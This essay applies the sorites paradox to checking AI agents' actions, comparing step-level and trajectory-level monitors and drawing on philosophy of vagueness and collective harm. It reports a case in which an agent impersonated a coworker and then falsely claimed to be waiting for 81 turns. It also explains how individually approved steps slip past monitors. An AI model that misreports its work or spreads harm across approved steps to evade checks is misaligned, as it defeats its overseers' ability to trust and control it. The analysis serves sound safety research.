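# Harmless steps that add up to harm: the sorites problem in verifying what AI agents do

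## How approved steps can add up to harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions, such as sending messages, calling software tools or moving money, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Companies that deploy agents usually check the agents' actions before they take effect. A common design looks at one proposed action at a time and allows it if it seems harmless. This works against an action that is dangerous by itself, but it doesn't check whether several hundred approved actions are acceptable together.

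The sorites paradox captures part of the problem of verifying what AI agents do. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, yet a million grains do make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Similarly, one agent action may be harmless, and adding a single action may never seem to turn a harmless sequence into a harmful one, yet many such actions together can be harmful. Approved steps can also add up to harm in ways that don't involve this paradox.

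### The sales assistant

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent as a sales assistant and tells it to win back a customer who has stopped buying. An automated checker reads each message before it goes out and decides whether it is pestering or manipulative. One message mentions a sale, another asks whether the customer saw the last one, and a third says, truthfully, that an item in the customer's basket is running low. The checker reasonably approves each message, but by the end of the month the customer has received 300 of them.

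To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each message does 0.01 units of harm, counting annoyance, lost time and pressure to buy on one scale. The checker cannot detect harm below 0.05 units, and the shop considers a total of 1 unit in a month unacceptable. At ten messages a day, the total reaches that limit on the tenth day, with message 100. After 300 messages, it is 300 × 0.01 = 3 units, three times the limit, and the checker has flagged none of the messages. Nobody measures annoyance this precisely, and whether one more message does any harm is disputed, but the example assumes for now that it does.

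An agent's *trajectory*, or run, is the full ordered record of what it did and observed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations. A *prefix* is the part of that record up to a given step. The sales assistant's prefix at message 40 contains its first 40 messages and any replies from the customer.

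Which actions count as steps is partly a choice. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. The log contains 98 agent actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message matter, because only they changed anything outside the agent. In the sales example, the messages are the steps worth counting because nothing else reaches the customer.

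A *step-level check* judges one proposed action, with little or no record of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check in Claude Code, a coding agent. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have sent each tool call through a classifier, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier sees some context, such as whether a code repository is public, but it judges only the single action. In a company study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the study planted, while the human testers caught 13.6%. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Only refusals count toward these limits, so 300 approved actions would not trigger the change.

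A *trajectory-level check* gives one verdict on all the actions in a run, or in a prefix of it, taken together. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests such checks on 1,000 runs, each labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, with no labels on individual steps.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a step-level guard, a model that can audit a finished run or read the run so far together with the next action before that action is taken. But a checker can read all 299 earlier messages and still judge only whether message 300 is acceptable, not whether the whole run is.

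A *borderline case* is one where a word such as "pestering" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Twenty-five messages in a month might be one.

### What "verified" can mean

People who say they have verified an agent's behavior may mean that they proved mathematically that the system has a stated property in every possible run, or that a language model judged an action acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies whose methods span the range between these two. Some researchers prove theorems about an agent's code. Others use model checking, an exhaustive search through the states that a formal model of the system can reach, or have a language model act as critic. A check can examine a complete plan in advance, each action as it comes up, or the finished record.

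Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, distinguish a *gate* from a *judge*. A gate is ordinary program logic, such as a pattern match or a test suite, and it returns the same answer every time. A judge is a call to a model with a question that no gate can settle. Both evaluate a single execution, and Afoud and Wu make no claim about all possible executions.

A proof is the strongest of these, but it covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and writing that property down is hard. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Gates have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Afoud and Wu remark that a gate passes any error its rule does not express. Learned judges have an additional weakness. Some verifier models give each action a numerical score, but according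 to *E-valuator* (2025), there is no guarantee about how often someone who uses those scores to call a trajectory incorrect will be wrong.

A method can be rigorous without covering much. A programmer could perhaps prove that the sales assistant never writes to the customer after ten at night in any run, and the proof would hold for all 300 messages. A simple check that blocks the thirty-first message in a month would help the customer more, because it limits the monthly total. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

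### A word with no sharp boundary

Steps that are each approved can still be harmful together because the rule for approving them uses a vague word, because small harms add up, because harmless parts combine into something harmful, or because small chances of disaster accumulate. Only the first of these is a true sorites problem.

Almost everyone would agree that sending someone 300 messages in a month is pestering and that sending one is not. Yet nobody can point to a number n such that n messages are fine and n + 1 are not. Message counts meet the three requirements that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for a sorites argument: the cases are ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighboring cases differ only slightly, and the word applies at one end of the series but not at the other.

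A checker that sees message 212 without its history is in effect judging whether one message is pestering. That is P(1), and the correct answer is no. The checker answers P(1) three hundred times and never considers P(300), whether three hundred messages are pestering. A checker with the history can ask whether message 212 turned an acceptable campaign into pestering, but the answer still seems to be no, for that message and for every other. In both cases, the mistake lies in reasoning from "no message makes the difference" to "the month was fine", rather than in judging any single message. Philosophers disagree about how to describe that mistake.

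Rules for AI systems are full of vague words, such as "harmful" and "misleading". *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that uncertainty about which norms a system should meet ultimately comes from vagueness in its specification, and uses the heap as the classic example of vagueness.

### Small harms that sum

Put the invented numbers back, and the sales assistant's month stops being vague. It has a quantity, the quantity adds, and the limit is sharp. Write h(t) for the *marginal harm* of step t, which is the harm of the run after that step minus the harm of the run before it. Let θ be the smallest harm that the checker can notice, L the limit for the run, and N the number of steps. Every step passes and the run fails when

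h(t) < θ for every t, and yet h(1) + h(2) + … + h(N) ≥ L.

With θ = 0.05, L = 1 and N = 300, the sales assistant easily meets this condition. Step checks are enough for shorter runs. If every step adds less than θ, then N steps add less than N × θ, so a run of at most L/θ = 20 messages cannot reach the limit. At 300 messages, this bound guarantees only that the total stays below 15. An equally coarse checker that looked at the running total instead of the latest message would notice something at message 5.

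Real harms seldom add up this neatly. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same account until other readings become harder to consider. They present this as a scenario to investigate, not as evidence that every system behaves this way. In such a case the thirtieth reply may do more harm than the first, so h(t), the harm from step t, rises as the run goes on. It can also be negative, when a later reply corrects an earlier one.

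Repetition is not harmful in itself. Three hundred delivery notices that a customer asked for might do no harm, and Li and colleagues point out that repetition can strengthen learning or give useful support. They therefore want an assessor to name the adverse outcome first and then study how use of the system relates to it. The sales example should be treated the same way. Its 0.01 represents unwanted pressure, so a message that exerts none should count as zero.

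### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Sometimes there is nothing to add up, because each part does no harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, open with an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary outside the organization. Reading the file belongs to the job, and so does sending email. Together they are a data leak. In symbols:

harm(read) = 0, harm(email) = 0, harm(read, then email) > 0.

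Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the general condition as one in which a safety test returns "safe" for every action in its immediate context, but the run as a whole still violates a safety requirement. They describe such actions as "compounding into violations", which invites confusion with compound probabilities. Nothing grows from step to step here, and the violation consists of the reading followed by the email.

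*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that parts can add up to harm even when each one has been checked perfectly, so certifying every component separately does not certify the collection. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities, plus rules that say which capabilities jointly unlock another. Suppose anyone who holds both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f, and f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can reach it if they pool their capabilities. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reaches the same result in a couple of lines, using a simple language of if-then rules and the single rule "p₁ and p₂ give q".

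Spera concedes that the mathematics is old, and that security researchers have studied for decades how modest privileges combine into large ones. The underlying structure is common in agents' work. In 42.6% of the multi-tool runs that Spera took from public benchmarks, some step needed several earlier results at once. The figure doesn't measure how often this does damage, and many of the cases must be harmless, as when an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

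Facts, like powers, can combine to cause harm. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screens, includes tasks in which the harm depends on three facts, one about a person, one about an object and one that links them. No page contains more than one of these facts. In a hypothetical case, one page lists an allergy, another lists an ingredient, and a third names the person who will receive the order. In the test, the request and each page are harmless on their own. The harm occurs at the final confirmation, an irreversible click at the end of ten to twelve steps. A checker that sees only that click has no reason to object, so it would need to remember the three pages to recognize the harm.

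### Small chances that compound

A run can also do no harm at all and still have been unacceptable, because of what might have happened. Suppose that each run has a chance ε of ending in disaster, and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others. One run goes well with probability 1 − ε, and N runs all go well with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

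1 − (1 − ε)^N.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers a safeguard that fails in 5% of runs (ε = 0.05). The chance of at least one failure is 48.7% after thirteen runs and 51.2% after fourteen. The same calculation works for steps within a run. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that every step is correct drops below one half at 69 steps. As a rule of thumb, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 0.69/ε runs or steps.

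Suppose each of the sales assistant's messages has a one in a thousand chance (again an invented figure) of including another customer's account details. A checker can reasonably approve each message, but over 300 messages the chance of at least one disclosure is about 26%.

Compounding resembles summing, and one can calculate it as a sum by assigning each message its expected harm, the chance of disaster times the damage. But the two differ in what happens in any particular month. Message 100 adds to the annoyance of the 99 before it, whereas a message that happens to disclose nothing leaves no harm behind, and message 300 is no more dangerous than message 1.

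The formula requires failures to be independent across runs, as Wu and colleagues stress. Without independence, a 5% chance of failure in each of fourteen runs implies only that the chance of at least one failure is between 5% and 70%. It is 5% if the failures always coincide, for instance because the safeguard has one blind spot that matters either in every run or in none. It is 70% only if no two failures ever occur together.

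Measured results have differed from the formula's predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares how agents do on pieces of software work separately and chained together. If the pieces failed independently, agents would have completed 41.4% of the chains of 20 pieces, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which did not retest every intermediate result, and part from real competence. The failures here are unfinished tasks rather than disasters, but the faulty assumption of independence is the same.

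The chance of a violation per step can also jump partway through a run. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate that in the research and communication tasks they studied, an agent that had reached even a mildly risky state had an 85% chance of a violation within the next five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the estimate stayed below 5% from any state. Their labels depend mostly on which tool the agent used and don't distinguish a careful email from a careless one, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, the contrast is large enough to show that using a single ε for all agents and all moments is a simplification.

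### Telling the four apart

Most cases can be classified by asking whether the order of the steps matters, whether the harm grows gradually, and whether removing any one step undoes the harm. The answers indicate what sort of remedy could work.

| How the whole goes wrong | Does order matter? | Does the harm grow gradually? | Does removing one step undo it? | What a remedy has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
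| Vague word | No, if only the count matters | Yes, with no clear starting point | No | A line that somebody draws, or a person to decide borderline cases |
| Small harms that sum | No, if they simply add | Yes | Only right at the limit | A running total with a limit |
| Harmless parts combined | Often | No, it arrives with the last part | Yes, if the whole needs that part | A memory of earlier steps, and a block on the one that completes the harm |
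| Small chances compounded | No, if they are independent | The risk grows; the harm comes all at once | Beforehand it only lowers the odds; afterwards, only the step that failed would | A smaller chance per step, or fewer steps |

In Spera's model an agent never loses a capability, so the order in which it acquires capabilities doesn't matter. The order of actions does, because an agent that sends its email before reading the confidential file has leaked nothing, at least until it writes again.

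The three questions don't distinguish a vague word from a sum of small harms. Removing one message from a month of 300 changes neither verdict, and under the invented numbers the shop would have to remove 201 to get back under the limit. The difference is whether people who had all the facts could still disagree. If the shop could measure the customer's harm to two decimal places, that would settle whether the harm exceeded the limit. But people could know every message and every reaction to it and still disagree over whether 25 messages were pestering. An operator who writes "no more than 30 messages a month" into the rules replaces the vague word with a count, which makes the rule checkable but leaves open whether 30 was the right number.

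A single month of the sales assistant's work can go wrong in all four ways, and one remedy cannot replace the others. A cap of 30 messages limits the total harm to 0.3 units and cuts the chance of disclosing someone's account details from 26% to about 3%. But some customers will still consider 30 messages pestering, and the assistant needs only one message to leak a file.

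## The tolerance principle and why the induction fails

Someone who looks back over 300 approved messages and concludes that the customer had a harmless month is relying on an argument, whether or not they have written it down. It has the same shape as Eubulides's puzzle about the heap. For an agent's run, it goes like this:

1. The empty run, in which the agent has done nothing, is harmless.
2. If a run is harmless and the next action passes the step-level check, then the longer run is harmless.
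3. Therefore every run whose actions all pass the check is harmless.

The conclusion would be useful because it would certify runs of any length, and the operator would only have to check individual actions.

### Three forms of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the heap argument in several forms, and each has a counterpart for runs. Write H(n) for "the run is harmless after n steps", and suppose that every step passes the check. The *conditional* form lists the steps: H(0); if H(0), then H(1); if H(1), then H(2); and so on up to H(300). For the sales assistant that makes 300 separate "if" statements, one for each message the checker approved. The *inductive* form replaces the list with a single general premise, as in a mathematical proof by induction:

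H(0), and for every n, if H(n) then H(n + 1); therefore H(n) for every n.

The *line-drawing* form starts from the fact that the empty run is harmless and the run of 300 messages is not. So, for some n, H(n) is true and H(n + 1) is false. This means that one message, which the checker approved, turned a harmless campaign into a harmful one. That is almost as hard to believe as the claim that 300 messages are harmless, because no message seems a likely candidate.

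The argument is valid by ordinary standards. It uses only *modus ponens*, the rule that takes "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". H(0) and "if H(0), then H(1)" give H(1), H(1) and the next conditional give H(2), and after 300 applications of the rule the argument reaches H(300). Dinis (2017) warns in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* that anyone who rejects the argument as invalid calls modus ponens or mathematical induction into question.

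Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* lists three responses: rejecting a premise, rejecting the validity of the argument, and accepting the conclusion. Accepting the conclusion doesn't work, because the argument also runs backwards. If 300 messages are pestering, then so are 299, and eventually a customer who has received nothing has been pestered. The first premise is also hard to reject. An agent that does nothing can harm someone who relies on it for a warning, but a shop that sends no messages pesters nobody. The fault must therefore lie in the second premise or in the chaining of the steps.

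The fault in the argument is easy to find when harm has a measure and a limit. With the invented figures for the sales assistant, the check approves message 100, which brings the total to the limit, so the second premise is false at n = 99. The induction itself is valid. If the check refused any message that would bring the total to the limit, the second premise would be true and the argument sound. The condition that such a check preserves is called an inductive invariant. A word such as "pestering" is harder to deal with because nobody can say at which n the premise fails.

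### Why the second premise is tempting

The general claim behind the second premise is the *tolerance principle*: a small enough change never makes the difference between a word applying and not applying. The philosopher Crispin Wright introduced the term "tolerance" in the 1970s. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, write the principle as a formula:

for all x and y, if x is P and x ~ y, then y is P.

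The expression x ~ y means that x and y are too similar, in the respects that matter for P, for P to apply to one and not the other. For example, a nanosecond's difference in age seems too small to matter to whether a person is young.

Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, use the example of a line of men, the first 1.2 meters tall and each of the others one millimeter taller than the man in front. If the first man is short, and an extra millimeter never makes a short man not short, then the man a thousand places back is short, even though he is 2.2 meters tall. Dean and Sanders point out that the argument also assumes that enough copies of a tiny length, laid end to end, will exceed any other length. Counts of messages satisfy this assumption, but harm need not. If each message annoyed the customer half as much as the one before,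 starting at 0.01 units, the total would never exceed 0.02 units however long the campaign went on. An operator who could show that harm shrinks in this way would have a certificate for a campaign of any length, but the certificate would rest on the bounded sum and not on the tolerance principle.

People make the same mistake in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who doesn't care about the weight one chocolate will add, and on the unpleasant task that could always just as well wait until tomorrow. The self-torturer, an imaginary person who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in pain, is in a similar position. According to Asgeirsson, the moral philosopher Larry Temkin thinks the sorites depends on treating insignificant differences as no difference at all. On this diagnosis, "one more message makes no difference" is true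 if it means that one message makes no *significant* difference, but the paradoxical conclusion doesn't follow, because many insignificant differences can add up to a significant one. The conclusion follows only if the claim means that one message makes no difference *whatsoever*, and that is false.

Temkin's diagnosis fits the sales assistant's checker well, because each message does less harm than the checker can detect. "No harm detected" is a correct report about every message, and the error is reading it as "no harm". The diagnosis is less decisive for vague words, because some logicians deny that the strong reading of tolerance is false.

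There is a second source of temptation, which is that "looks the same" seems as if it ought to chain. If A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, then it is natural to expect A to look the same as C. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, shows why reports of sameness don't behave like this, using a robot that measures the sugar in coffee. Its sensor reads in units of ten grains and is slightly unreliable, so a cup with n grains can give any reading from (n − 4)/10 to (n + 4)/10, with both figures rounded down. Two identical cups can therefore give readings one unit apart, and the robot sensibly reports two cups as equally sweet unless their readings differ by more than one. Cups that differ by a single grain always come out as equally sweet. Cups that are far enough apart always come out as different. (Halpern puts this distance at eighteen grains, but the formula gives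 28.)

The robot's readings are ordinary numbers, so if two readings each equal a third, they equal each other. Its reports of "equally sweet" don't follow this rule because they allow for error. So a checker that compares each campaign only with the one a message shorter will report no change every time. If it compared the campaign with the one at the start of the month, the difference would soon be obvious.

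Halpern also suggests that people readily accept the second premise because they imagine being asked for the first time. A person who has just decided that a pile of sand is a heap will probably still call it a heap after one grain is removed. Halpern suspects that this is empirically true, though he offers no experiment. The premise becomes false only when the question is repeated many times, and people don't think of that case. A step-level check with no memory evaluates every step as if it were the first.

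### What theories of vagueness imply about the premise

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view there is a last acceptable number of messages, say 37, and the second premise is false at exactly that number. Williamson uses a margin for error to explain why nobody can find it. Where knowledge is inexact, a person can *know* H(n) only if H(n + 1) is also true. This principle is true and closely resembles the tempting second premise, but it cannot be applied twice in a row, because the second application requires someone to know H(n + 1), and the first shows only that H(n + 1) is true. Dinis objects that nobody uses the word "heap" as if one grain could matter, and that epistemicists don't explain how words get such precise boundaries. If epistemicists are right, every campaign beyond the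 hidden number is pestering, whatever the checker approved along the way.

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, think that nobody has settled exactly what a vague word means. They call a sentence true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, or "sharpening". Suppose that the last acceptable number of messages could reasonably be anything from 15 to 60. The claim "if 20 messages are acceptable, so are 21" is true on every sharpening except the one that stops at 20, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every other conditional in that range. The general premise, however, is false, because each sharpening stops somewhere. So it is true that some message makes the difference, but there is no particular message of which this is true. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, and Dinis reports the further complaint that it is itself vague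 which sharpenings are acceptable. A supervaluationist could certify a campaign of up to 15 messages, which is acceptable on every sharpening, but not one of 300, which is pestering on every sharpening.

Degree theorists allow sentences to be partly true. In the standard version, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost between its "if" part and its "then" part. Suppose that H(0) is completely true (value 1) and that each conditional has the value 0.99. Then each message lowers the truth of "this campaign is harmless" by 0.01, and after 100 messages its value is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. The conclusion is completely false even though all 100 conditionals are almost completely true. (If the losses multiply instead, the value after 100 messages is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.) The philosopher Nicholas Smith replaces tolerance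 with a weaker principle, *closeness*, on which very similar cases must have very similar degrees of truth. Closeness is compatible with a slow slide from 1 to 0, so the induction does not follow from it. An operator who insisted on a value of at least 0.9 could approve ten messages under either calculation. Halpern asks where such numbers could come from, and points out that "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise claim.

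Contextualists hold that what counts as pestering shifts as a person considers one case after another. In Hans Kamp's version, each conditional is true in the context in which someone considers it, but the general premise is false because it contradicts what the person already accepts. Diana Raffman argues that two neighboring cases always get the same verdict when a person judges them *together*, and that people mistake this for the claim that they get the same verdict when judged separately. A contextualist would say that 300 approvals do not add up to one approval of the month, because each belongs to a different context. A certificate would have to keep a single context fixed from the first message to the last, and then one of the conditionals would fail. Critics reply that this describes the psychology of speakers and doesn't address the paradox, which is about numbers of grains whether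 or not anybody is looking at them. That objection hardly weakens contextualism as an account of how a series of checks goes wrong.

Finally, some logicians keep the tolerance principle but restrict how its steps can be chained. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2012) starts from an ordinary sharp line, say at 30 messages, and counts two campaigns as similar if they differ by at most one message. A campaign is *strictly* acceptable if every similar campaign is on the acceptable side of the line, which holds up to 29 messages. It is *tolerantly* acceptable if at least one similar campaign is, which holds up to 31. A conditional is tolerantly true if its "then" part holds tolerantly whenever its "if" part holds strictly. All 300 conditionals pass this test, yet a campaign of 32 messages is not even tolerantly acceptable. Strict acceptability at 29 messages therefore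 supports tolerant acceptability two steps later, but no further. In the 2022 paper, the same group shows that each single step of the sorites is valid in their logic, but that the result of one step cannot always serve as the starting point of the next. Arguments that don't mention similarity keep all their usual validity. The line at 31 is still sharp, and the group concedes that the 2012 system leaves out the vagueness of "borderline" itself. Even so, this is perhaps the closest description of the operator's mistake, which is to take a verdict that is good enough as a conclusion and reuse it as a premise, where the standard should be higher.

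None of these theories can justify a certificate for runs of unlimited length, because on all of them 300 unwanted messages are harmful. They can justify a certificate for short runs, but somebody has to supply a number that determines how long those runs can be, such as the lowest reasonable cutoff or the truth lost per message. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler took the more radical position that vague words apply to nothing. On that view no campaign is ever pestering, but no campaign is ever harmless either, so an operator still couldn't certify one as harmless.

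### The forced march

An operator might try to avoid the theory by giving a good judge the whole history and asking it, before every message, whether the campaign is still acceptable, but this puts the judge in the position of the speaker in the *forced march*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this informal version of the paradox to Terence Horgan and Scott Soames. The speaker must classify each item in a series in turn. She has to say that one grain is not a heap, and if that is right, she has to say the same of two grains, then of three, and eventually of a million.

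The judge's log will contain 301 verdicts, one for each number of messages from 0 to 300. Suppose that the first is "acceptable" and the last is "pestering". Then some verdict is the first to differ from "acceptable", and the verdict just before it was for a campaign one message shorter. This is the line-drawing argument again, applied to records in a log, which are not vague. So the judge's verdicts have a sharp boundary even if pestering itself does not. The judge can avoid a switch only by calling 300 messages acceptable too.

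Giving the judge more options doesn't change this. Halpern notes that a speaker who may answer "I'm not prepared to say" must still start giving that answer at some point. Likewise, if a judge can refer doubtful cases to a person, some message will be the first one it refers. A judge that switches at message 28 in one run and at message 41 in another still switches in each run.

In *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, Tzouvaras (2026) proposes an account of how human observers come to change their verdicts. He defines a thing as changing imperceptibly, with respect to some property, if an observer who watches it at two consecutive moments always gives the same verdict at both. The verdict can then change only while the observer isn't watching, and Tzouvaras cites specialists in vision and attention to argue that people never watch without interruption. This may be a fair description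 of someone looking at a growing pile of sand, but it gives an operator little reassurance, because software can read every message without a break. If software that did so met Tzouvaras's condition, its verdict could never change, and it would still be approving at message 300.

Courts also face forced marches. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time" and each defendant in a series of otherwise identical cases has waited one day longer than the last. A single day cannot make a delay unreasonable, but a court that hears all the cases must at some point let one prosecution proceed and dismiss the charges against the next defendant. Raffman's later theory would justify this. She argues that a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places and that competent speakers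 simply stop at one of them. Among ballerinas, for example, "old" might stop applying at 33 or at 32. On this view, a judge that refuses message 28 and another that refuses message 34 can both be using "pestering" correctly, although any fixed limit is then open to the charge that it is arbitrary.

A judge that approves message 30 but refuses message 31 will have trouble justifying the change by pointing to message 31 itself, which may be just as polite and truthful. The only good reason to refuse it is that 30 others came before it. A judge whose instructions let it refuse only when it finds fault with the newest message therefore has no reason ever to switch.

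Raffman observes that when a speaker on a forced march finally changes her verdict, she also reclassifies several earlier items that she had put in the other category moments before. A judge that behaved like this might refuse message 40 and, at the same time, reclassify the campaign as pestering from about message 35 onward. An auditor reading the finished log can correct the earlier verdicts, but a check that runs before each message is sent can't take back the five the customer has already received. The check therefore needs to stop the campaign some messages before the point where it would first classify them as pestering with confidence.

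## Can every single step really be harmless?

The arithmetic for the sales assistant assumed that each message does 0.01 units of harm. Someone could object that if the customer can't tell a month of 212 messages from a month of 211, then message 212 did no harm, however unpleasant the month became. Philosophers have argued about claims of this kind since at least the 1970s, usually by imagining machines that cause pain in tiny steps. These examples are easier to study because they involve only one kind of harm and everyone agrees that the end of the series is terrible.

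### Two machines

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a version in which a machine with a thousand settings gives a victim electric shocks. A thousand people, the *harmless torturers*, each turn the dial up by one notch. Each notch raises the current too little for the victim to feel the change, but at the last setting the pain is excruciating. Each torturer seems to be right in saying that the victim would have suffered just as much without his turn of the dial.

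Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one. Nefsky objects that this doesn't settle which acts belong to the set. A torturer who made no difference to the victim's pain can deny that his act was among those that caused it. Parfit proposed further principles to decide which acts belong, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

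Membership is not a problem if one person takes all the steps. In Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a person wears a device with settings numbered 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may try out all the settings before returning to her current one and deciding whether to move up by one for $10,000. She can never permanently go back down. She can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, but she easily can between distant ones, and the highest settings are agony. White (2017) explains that by setting 1,000 she would gladly return all $10,000,000 to turn the device off.

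Yet in any given week the next setting feels no worse and pays $10,000 more. So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Circular preferences like these are called *intransitive*, and they are irrational under the standard theory of rational choice. This is puzzling because each of her preferences seems sensible.

The torturers' excuse and the self-torturer's reasoning both depend on the assumption that if two settings feel the same, the higher one can't be worse.

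### Must some step hurt more?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that the harmless torturers could not exist. He is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results make it right or wrong. That view gives no reason to condemn an act that makes no difference.

Kagan begins with an easier case, a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases don't affect the order. But a customer who doesn't know how many others are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group whose total triggers an order, which leads to 25 more chickens being factory farmed. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering, just as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. He accepts that this result depends on the customer not knowing how many others are buying. A customer who knew that exactly 66 others were buying that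 day would know that a 67th purchase made no difference.

He then argues that the torture machine must work in the same way. Suppose someone asks the victim, "Are you in pain?" At setting 0 the answer is no, and at setting 1,000 it is yes. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer would still have to be no at setting 1,000. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before. The difference may be slight, such as a hesitant "no" instead of a confident one, or reports of mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

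Comparing two neighboring settings directly could miss such a difference. Settings 66 and 67 might seem alike to the victim, but 66 might also seem the same as 0 while 67 does not. Philosophers call this method of comparing each setting with a third *triangulation*. Since any torturer might be the one who crosses a threshold, every turn of the dial has an expected harm, as does every purchase of a chicken.

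Vance (2025) objects that thresholds are incompatible with Parfit's case, because Parfit rules out any perceivable difference between neighboring settings and a threshold would be a perceivable difference. But Kagan argues that Parfit's description contradicts itself, so repeating it can't refute him. An opponent has to find a faulty step in his argument.

In a 2011 reply, Julia Nefsky challenged the assumptions Kagan's argument makes about vagueness and about how reliably people report their own experience. In the forced march, the victim may first say "yes" at setting 67 only because she had to switch somewhere, and she might switch at 71 if she went through the series again. Kagan treats her answers as spontaneous reports of how each setting feels, so that a change in the answer indicates a change in the feeling. His argument needs that assumption, which is far from obvious near the borderline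 of a vague word such as "pain".

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. Gunnemyr argues that every case of this kind has a threshold according to three leading theories of vagueness: epistemicism, supervaluationism, and three-valued logic, which adds a third value between true and false. But none of these theories implies that anyone can perceive the threshold. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing an imperceptible threshold need not do any harm that matters, and each torturer can still use that as an excuse.

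Gunnemyr finds problems with two ways of repairing Kagan's argument. One assumes that "cannot perceive the difference between" is transitive, which the sorites gives good reason to doubt. The other assumes that triangulation always works, so that some third setting always reveals the difference, as setting 0 did for settings 66 and 67. Without such a repair, the existence of a threshold doesn't help Kagan much. The remaining question is whether imperceptible differences matter.

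### Vague words and graded pain

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that they do, and that the apparent paradox comes from confusing vagueness with degree. His blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "feels the same". It can mean that a person can't tell two experiences apart, or that the experiences really are alike. Only the second relation has to be transitive, as with the readings of Halpern's robot. So setting 1 may be slightly more painful than setting 0 even though the self-torturer can't tell. Somewhere along the dial there is a best compromise between money and pain, but she is uncertain where it is.

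Chappell adds in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded". The self-torturer wants less pain rather than more at every point on the dial, so she doesn't need to know where pain begins, even though it may be vague whether the word "painful" applies at setting 70. When someone describes a goal with a vague word, Chappell recommends asking whether the person cares about the word or about the quantity behind it. A man who worries about going bald, for instance, usually worries about what other people will think of his appearance, and they can think a little worse of him with each stage of hair loss. Chappell allows an exception for whimsical wishes, such as a child's wish to be inside a cloud, where it may be vague whether the wish ever came true.

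This view doesn't require Kagan's threshold. In another post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a dial with 1,000 notches adds 1,000 units of pain in total. If the pain rises evenly, each notch adds 1 unit. If it rises only at ten notches, by 100 units each, then a torturer who doesn't know which notches those are has a 1% chance of adding 100 units with each turn, and the expected harm is again 1 unit.

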